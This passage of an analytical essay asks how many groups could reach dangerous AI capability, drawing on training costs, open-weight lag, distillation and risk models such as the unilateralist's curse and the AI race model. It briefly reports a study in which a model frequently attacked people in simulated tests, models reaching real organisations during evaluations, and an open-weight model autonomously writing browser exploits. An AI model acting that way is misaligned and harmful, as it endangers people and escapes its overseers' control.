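Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. The model had 27 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and solved 40 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of the ARC-AGI test. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5 per cent in the same comparison. Sapient attributed the result to a design with two linked parts, one fast and one slow. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then tried the model on puzzles that were not public, where it scored 32 per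 cent. ARC Prize also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well, and that most of the benefit came from having the network revise its answer repeatedly.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, simplified the idea in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 per cent on the harder second version, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5 per cent.

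These models were cheap and built without following the usual recipe for progress, and no customer would have asked for them. They could solve only the kind of puzzle they were trained on. To become disruptive in Christensen's sense, they would have had to improve faster than the large models, but the large models have improved much faster on this test. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version of the test in May 2025. Its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, and 70.3 per cent on the standard setup of a third version that ARC Prize had introduced that March.

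Repeated revision may still turn out to matter for general-purpose AI. If it does, the large labs can read about it as easily as anyone, since Jolicoeur-Martineau published the method and the code. The better of the two models came from one person at one of the world's largest electronics companies, so it is another case of a very small team inside a very large firm.

### New labs founded by departing researchers

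Researchers who leave the large labs are better placed than most outsiders to find something their old employers missed. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, from November 2025, notes that many of them work on areas they consider neglected, such as safety or understanding the physical world. Spin-outs in the disk drive industry did the same. The best-known of the founders' new labs had raised large sums before they had much to show.

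| Lab | Founders' earlier employers include | Money raised | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | About $3 billion by April 2025 | No model or product by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion by July 2025 | Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models, in October 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million by September 2025 | No major result by the end of 2025 |
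| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google | $480 million by January 2026 | None when it raised the money |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion by March 2026 | None when it raised the money |

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and it had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $32 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with about 30 employees. Periodic Labs wants to use AI and automated laboratories to discover new materials. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is working on models that learn how the physical world behaves. If the important method turns out to be one that the large labs have neglected, people like these seem likely to find it.

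These labs might not be able to develop a breakthrough alone. Axios put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected it to approach $1 billion soon. At those prices, even Safe Superintelligence could have paid for only a handful of training runs. A method that needs far less compute would remove the obstacle, but none of these labs had shown one by the dates in the table.

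They also have trouble keeping people. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, went to Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that year and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. In other cases, a large company has taken most of a start-up's team at once. Contrary Research describes how Amazon did this with Adept, and how Google paid Character.AI's investors 2.5 times the company's earlier $1 billion valuation. The buyers presented several of these deals as licensing and hiring to avoid the scrutiny a takeover would attract.

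The inventors of the transformer are the clearest test of what know-how can do without money on the scale of Microsoft's. All eight left Google, and most of them founded or joined start-ups. These businesses were together worth about $4.1 billion in 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives, but none has become a leading frontier lab, and several of the inventors have gone back to large companies. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in the deal just described and has since moved to OpenAI. In 2026 Nvidia hired Ashish Vaswani and the team from his company, Essential AI.

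### Small firms that work on a large lab's model

Some small firms make discoveries without training a frontier model. In November 2026, as The Quantum Insider reported, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. To answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of data, a computer has to read some of its entries. For some specially structured problems, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The theorem rules out an advantage that large on most random inputs.

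The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean has certified it, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the conjecture, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof is a major result in theoretical computer science, and a start-up got it before any of the large labs.

But the system ran on an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. Physical Superintelligence chose the problem and built the software that directed the model, while Anthropic supplied much of the ability to reason. The credit is hard to divide because nobody has reported how well the model works with simpler software, or the software with a weaker model. The start-up is inventive, but it does not count as an independent group however the credit is divided, because it needs Anthropic's permission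 to use the model.

A firm that did similar work with an open-weight model would be independent, but its model would be some months behind the best ones. Its chances of success would depend on how much clever software could make up for the gap.

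## How many independent groups can reach dangerous capabilities

A model some months behind the best one puts a firm at a disadvantage if it wants to prove a theorem before anyone else, but the lag matters much less to somebody who wants help with a weapon.

Premise 4, that many independent groups could take the step to dangerous AI, therefore conflates two numbers. The first is how many groups could reach a capability before anyone else, which is probably about ten with present methods. The second is how many could eventually reach it by training, copying or downloading a model, which has no obvious limit once someone publishes a model's weights.

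### Who could get there first

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising quickly. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Because chips have improved, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing each year, so training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer must multiply its spending by about 43 in three years just to keep its place.

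*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest models would cost over $1 billion to train by 2027. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. These estimates include only a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of their working life the run uses. A newcomer that had to buy the chips outright would need much more money at the start.

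Anthropic's models have needed less compute than the trend might suggest. In December 2026 its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes data that labs rarely share on how well the company's models predict text. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times that. The Anthropic figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the figure covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more.

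At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. The run would then take 69 million chip-hours, or just under four months on 25,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, enough for 800 such runs at once if the owners had no other use for it.

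Hundreds of companies and most governments could find $140 million for a final training run, but few are at the frontier, partly because that run is a small part of the expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and $140 million is 1.4 per cent of that. Much of the rest serves customers, but some pays for the experiments and failed runs from which staff learn how to get so much out of 10^26 FLOP. A newcomer with $140 million could buy the run without knowing how to get the same results from it.

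About three developers are at the very top. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as back among the top three labs after its new model matched OpenAI's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026, with Google's close behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models.

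Other companies have the compute or the skill to be serious contenders. SpaceXAI has the largest known data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta is building one that should have more than twice as much by January 2028. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon have released strong open-weight models. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that makes nine. A complete count would be somewhat higher, and it would certainly rise if the compute threshold were lower. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, though many came from the same few companies.

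### How a fixed capability becomes cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls as better algorithms reduce the number of operations and better chips reduce the price of each one. If algorithms halve the compute needed every year and chips improve 1.49 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the cost falls by about two-thirds a year.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today. After t years it costs $1 billion / 3^t, which equals $10 million when 3^t is 100. So

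t = ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years.

After another 4.2 years it costs $100,000. The answer depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (better chips only) | 11.5 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |

Mukunda's figure, quoted earlier, of a five- to tenfold fall each year is for the price of using a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Training costs are harder to observe. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods introduced since would achieve the same result with a third as much compute. That would fit a threefold fall in training costs, but it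 is one person's guess about one model.

Small disk drives had to catch up with the growing demands of mainframe buyers, but the level of capability at which an AI model becomes dangerous stays fixed. At Christensen's growth rates, 8-inch drives needed 9.6 years to meet mainframe demand, and would have needed 5.9 if that demand had stayed constant. A cheap AI model may become able to help with a biological weapon even if it never satisfies a frontier lab's customers.

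Cheaper training also helps the leaders, which is the main point of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper distinguishes an access effect, by which more groups can afford a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, by which every group gets a better model for the same money. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a small lab spends $10 million, and the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year. The small lab can train the leader's present model after 4.2 years, but by then the leader's $1 billion buys what would now cost $100 billion. The leader is still a hundred times ahead in effective compute, and further ahead if it has raised its budget.

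Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these capabilities will then spread. The number of groups that could be first can therefore stay small indefinitely while the number that can follow keeps growing. Their argument holds only if the leaders can use each improvement as well as anyone else can. It would fail for a method that an outsider kept secret, or for a task on which more compute stopped helping.

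Small groups may also gain less from better algorithms than the usual figures imply. A standard estimate is that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main algorithmic inventions on small models and found that together they explained less than a factor of ten. From published work, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. That left more than 99 per cent of the estimated gain unexplained.

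Gundlach and colleagues then trained models at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over earlier recurrent networks grew with compute, although many other inventions helped about equally at every scale. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers.

A gain of less than 100 times over eleven years is at most 1.5 times a year. Combined with cheaper chips, this cuts costs for small models by at most 2.3 times a year, so the step from $1 billion to $10 million takes at least 5.6 years. If the gain is instead 2.5 times a year, as measured at the frontier, the step takes 3.5 years. The cost of a capability would presumably fall at a rate between these two, and more slowly as it approaches a modest budget. Extending the frontier rate to a group with ten chips is therefore likely to underestimate how long that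 group will take to reach the capability.

### How far behind the followers are

In practice, well-funded followers match a new capability within months. Capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability and the first model from a given class of followers matching it. Researchers most often study this lag for open-weight models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The same method gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1, so the lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI, using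 its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Lags are longer in cybersecurity, which is more relevant to harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two slightly older open-weight models and found a shorter lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found that the measured lag depended on whether the test questions were public.

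| What was tested | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 (6–10 through most of 2025) | AISI |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

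The difference between public and private test results suggests that open-weight models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, perhaps because developers train on similar material. Three months is therefore probably an underestimate of their lag. It also measures only the lag behind released products. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and if the worry is who has a dangerous capability first, the lag should be measured from those models.

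Falling costs can't explain lags this short. If training costs fall threefold per year, a model costs only about 24 per cent less to train after three months and 47 per cent less after seven. A company that follows the leaders this closely must either spend nearly as much as they did on a comparable model or benefit from their work. This limits the close followers to companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon.

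### Copying and downloading

Distillation is one way for a developer to benefit from a leading lab's work. The developer sends the lab's model a large number of questions, records its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Training a model by trial and error uses most of the compute on attempts that fail. Training on good answers avoids those attempts, and the developer doesn't have to discover how the stronger model learned to produce such answers.

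A model that is already good can learn to copy another from very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $20 at $2 per chip-hour. The new model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Most of its ability came from the open-weight model, which Alibaba had already used a great deal of compute to train, so that sum covers only the last step of training.

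A group that distils a closed model depends on that model's developer only until it has collected the model's answers. Distillation is less useful for getting ahead than for catching up, since the copy will rarely be much better than the original at the abilities it has copied.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train anything. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A user can rent that many for about $26 an hour. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Test scores may overstate these small models' abilities, since they have less room to store facts, but they have millions of potential users.

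The same page reports a result from October 2026. When developers fix a security flaw in a program such as Firefox, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, and for six releases of Firefox it worked out how to attack the flaw. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model did this autonomously. An attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so the test was easier than finding an unknown one. Still, this open-weight model was six or seven months behind the best at cybersecurity, and it produced working attacks on a browser that over 200 million people use.

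Closed models may have the same abilities, but their developers can train them to refuse and can cut off users who misbehave. A user who runs an open-weight model privately faces no such control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks it received. Someone with bad intentions may find a slightly weaker model that always complies more useful than a stronger one that sometimes refuses.

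The number of groups with a given capability depends largely on decisions by a few companies. Only a handful of developers have it until one of these companies releases the weights of a model with that capability. After that, anyone who has copied the weights can keep them.

### Specialised biological models

Most of the evidence so far concerns general-purpose models. Some specialized biological models can be far smaller. They learn from biological data instead of ordinary text and do one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's shape or generating plausible DNA sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about a hundredth as much as GPT-3. Evo 2, a much larger DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about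 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or $3 million at the rates used above.

Many universities and companies could pay for models of this size, so a count of frontier labs would miss most of the groups able to build one. However, such models mainly help people who already know a lot of biology. A novice cannot learn from a protein model what to ask for or how to do the laboratory work, and the model's predictions still have to be confirmed by experiment. Suitable training data is also limited. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on tasks involving them.

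A capable general-purpose model could supply some of the knowledge that users of these narrow models lack. If so, the danger depends on both, and the narrow models may be available well before the general one.

### A superintelligence built on gaming hardware

Everything above assumes that dangerous AI will resemble present language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than people at practically everything, to come from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet. Such an algorithm would fit premise 3 better than any real case in the history of AI, because until shortly before it led to ASI, it would be unimpressive and earn little money, and large labs would have no reason to fund it.

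Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has roughly the same structure throughout, and the instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome. With that one design, people learned to farm, do science and run companies, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

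The compute estimate comes from an earlier essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Every second, about 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each signal with about one operation, it needs at most 10^14 FLOP a second, roughly what a high-end gaming card can do. Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed.

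By 2025 Byrnes was guessing that one gaming card would be enough for training as well. He estimated that turning a method that seems irrelevant to ASI into ASI itself would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, done in two years or less. He expected that once the method was known, the groups able to train such a system would "probably number in the tens of thousands".

The guess that training would take about two weeks is optimistic even on Byrnes's own figures. A computer that learns at human speed would need about 20 years to gain 20 years of experience, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at 10^14 FLOP a second. Finishing in two weeks would take about 500 gaming cards, or more efficient learning than a person's. But 500 cards would cost about $800,000 at the 2023 price of $1,600 each, which a great many groups could afford, so the correction hardly affects the conclusion.

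The estimate of how much computation the brain does matters far more. In 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this is too high by a factor of at least 3,000. If the forecasters are right, 20 years of experience would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as a frontier training run does now, and the number of possible builders would be back to a few dozen at most. Nobody knows how much of the brain's activity an AI would have to reproduce, so the number of possible builders could plausibly be anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

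Byrnes also replies to an objection he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that someone would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare in profitable fields, but cites some ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. But AI played a part in the proof, which came in November 2026. If AI also helps to find a new kind of learning algorithm, the labs with the strongest models have an advantage in the search.

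Byrnes rejects this too. He expected language models to remain research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. That view was reasonable in 2025, but it is harder to hold now that they do original mathematics. The deeper claim, that developing them further will never lead to ASI, is still open.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute. Byrnes notes that transformers and recurrent networks improve with compute at different rates, and argues that a new method could improve at yet another rate. The transformer is good evidence that a new design can help as much as a thousands-fold increase in compute. But most of that benefit appeared at large scale, which favoured rich labs. Byrnes's argument requires a design that gives an even larger benefit at small scale, and the brain is the only example of one.

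Even on Byrnes's assumptions, the tens of thousands of builders could train the system only after someone else had worked out how. Finding the method could take decades, and few groups are trying. If the first team then went from an obscure prototype to ASI within months, the other builders might never have time to build their own. The scenario implies a very high chance that the first builder is small and hard to identify in advance, however many groups could have followed.

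In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) described a scenario that doesn't rely on the brain, in which a large number of people can make unsafe AGI before anyone can make a safe version. She thought this was most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on compute, if individuals gain access to much more compute, and if organisations can't keep their methods secret. She also mentioned a variant in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe ones that follow.

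She wrote in March 2020 that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, and that smaller teams reproduced it soon afterwards with far fewer resources. Large organisations still make most of the progress, and others still reproduce it quickly, but the companies that do so fastest are no longer small. Compute has mattered more than her scenario requires. Developers would have little reason to pay for five times as much of it every year if only software limited their progress.

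The leading labs have also become more secretive. In 2020 Bergal described strong norms of openness across machine learning and worried that companies would need to follow them to recruit. The outside assessment of Anthropic discussed below, however, had to omit most of its key evidence because the company feared the evidence would help competitors. Companies that release open-weight models work against this secrecy, since anyone can study a published model, though doing so reveals more about what the model can do than about how its developer trained it.

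### What AI researchers change

A team of five people could do much more if AI did most of its research. AI might reduce the number of people or the amount of compute a project needs, and these two changes would have very different effects on who can reach the frontier.

Google DeepMind has published some of the best evidence on the first possibility. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remained involved even though AI had automated parts of the process. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but around 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

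In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn. The interview and the report are hard to fully reconcile. AI could help with every model without making the whole process significantly faster, if some other part of the work limited its speed. The speed-up could also have come after the period the report covered, or Kavukcuoglu, who had new products to sell, may have put it more strongly than the company's safety staff would.

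At Anthropic, the change seems larger. METR, an independent group, spent time inside the company and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is the total speed-up, and a company whose compute spending grows fourfold a year would be expected to speed up somewhat even without using AI to do research. METR also describes considerable uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

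Automatic coding can save a lot of labour without speeding up a project by as much, because experiments still take time to run. Suppose people spend 70 per cent of a project's time writing code and analysing results, and the other 30 per cent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 7 + 30, or 37 per cent of the original time, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis were instant, it could go no more than 3.3 times as fast. To go faster than that, the team would need more compute or ideas that require fewer experiments. These percentages are invented, but there is a limit of this kind wherever experiments take time.

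So AI probably reduces the number of people a project needs, which helps small teams. It helps them less at the frontier, where compute costs far more than renting 25,000 chips and rich labs can use AI researchers too. AI researchers also need compute, so a lab with a hundred times as much can run a hundred times as many of them and give each more experiments to do. It can also use its own unreleased models, while an independent team is limited to open-weight ones.

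AI could still reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability by finding better algorithms faster, in line with Pilz, Heim and Brown's access effect. If the cost of that capability fell fivefold each year instead of threefold, it would drop from $1 billion to $10 million in 2.9 years instead of 4.2. Small groups would need to learn about the new algorithms, which is less likely if AI finds them inside a secretive lab. Once an algorithm leaks or someone rediscovers it, a team of five with an AI assistant should find it easier to use than a similar team would today.

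## Whether frontier AI should be kept in a few large labs

A small team with a good AI assistant may one day be able to rebuild what only a frontier lab can build now. People who favour concentration want to prevent or at least delay this by keeping the most capable models inside a few large companies. They think that fewer groups would cause fewer disasters, that large companies are more careful and easier to inspect, and that a big organisation's slowness holds back its riskier ideas. None of these claims depends on Christensen being right about disk drives, but each has weaknesses.

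### How risk grows with the number of groups

Suppose each of n groups has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that what happens at one group has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them avoid a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2 per cent, the result is 9.6 per cent for five groups and 64 per cent for fifty. Nobody knows the real value of p, but a regulator who accepted the formula would care a great deal about the number of groups, even if each one looked fairly safe.

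However, AI developers probably do not fail independently. The leading labs train similar networks by similar methods, and researchers move between them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic model that frequently attacked people in simulated tests, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in that model, but they found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

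The effect of shared flaws depends on how much of the risk is shared. In every row of this table, a single group has a risk of about 2 per cent.

| Where the risk comes from | 5 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mistakes | 9.6% | 64% |
| Half from each group's own mistakes, half from a flaw common to all | 5.9% | 40% |
| A 10% chance that current methods have a hidden defect, which would give each group a 20% risk | 6.7% | 10% |
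| Entirely from a flaw common to all | 2% | 2% |

The third row seems to me the most realistic for accidents, because researchers disagree about whether present safety methods will work on much stronger models, and the answer is likely to be similar for everyone who uses them. In that row, cutting the number of groups from fifty to five lowers the risk only from 10 to 6.7 per cent. Research that halved the chance of a hidden defect would lower it to 5 per cent with all fifty groups still working.

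The number of groups with a model matters more for misuse than for accidents. Fifty groups that download the same model share its flaws, but each decides for itself whether to attack somebody with it, so their intentions are much closer to independent than their accidents. The case for limiting the number of groups is therefore stronger for biological weapons and cyberattacks than for a model that escapes its developer's control.

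### Well-meaning groups and the unilateralist's curse

More groups can also mean more risk, even when all of them have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered actions that affect everyone and that any one member of a group can take alone. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. His decision alone was enough to cause harm, though many other people could have done the same and had not.

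In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one person wrongly takes a harmful action with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people does so with probability

1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person mistakenly acts 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody does so is about 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five, and nearly 100 per cent with fifty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts, and that estimate tends to rise further above the truth.

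Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits this description well, since any developer that has such a model can do it and no one can undo it. But concentration alone would still leave a large risk, because in this example five labs that decide separately have a 58 per cent chance of releasing something they should not. If the five took a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the probability would fall to about 3 per cent. The decision rule matters more here than whether there are five groups or fifty, although five can organise a vote more easily.

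Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority votes for some situations, along with pooling evidence and deferring to existing laws. They suggest that people who can't communicate should require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of their model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. One of their real examples is the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February. Those who agreed to wait were a large and scattered group, so such an agreement does not always require research to be concentrated in a few labs, though few of these scientists were competing for hundreds of billions of dollars.

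*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents, when those who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it. That is right, but allowing for fallibility helps only if developers realise that others have considered the same step and held back, which is hard to know in such a secretive industry.

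The historical objection is more awkward, because Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and that their principle might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers. Hornbein takes up this admission in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it. I don't think the historical record can settle the matter for AI, because a long series of moderate gains is little evidence about the chance of one enormous loss.

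Concentration also makes the opposite mistake, withholding a beneficial model, more likely. If the true value of releasing a model is +1, a lab with sole control would wrongly withhold it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that five labs would all withhold it is about 1 in 10,000. Letting fewer labs decide makes sense when a wrongful release would do far more damage than a wrongful refusal, which is plausible for a model that can help design a virus but much less so for one that can write legal contracts.

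### When an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous

So far, p has not depended on the number of groups. Competition might change p, since a lab with rivals has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

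µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If µ is 5, the best possible team leads the worst by 5 points, and recklessness rarely decides the race. If µ is 1, a weak team can often win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

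- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose s = µ/(en).
- If each knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If they know everyone's, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s cannot go above 1. With e at 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
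|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When all capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind and the leader skips more precautions to stay ahead. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, adding teams also raises the danger, unless skill matters so much that every team takes full precautions.

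Adding teams can lower the danger only when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This effect outweighs the extra competition only if µ is high enough. Going from two teams to five reduces the danger when µ is above about 3.8 if enmity is 0.5, and above about 7.3 if enmity is 1.

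Today's leading labs are closest to the case of public information, since they can test one another's released models, and the best of these have recently been almost equally capable. By this reasoning, another strong competitor would make things worse, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But their model assumes that each new team is as likely as the others to be the best. A start-up with a thousandth of the leader's compute would not normally change Δ, so the leader would have no reason to be less careful. The race model therefore supports mergers among the front-runners much better than it supports keeping small groups out.

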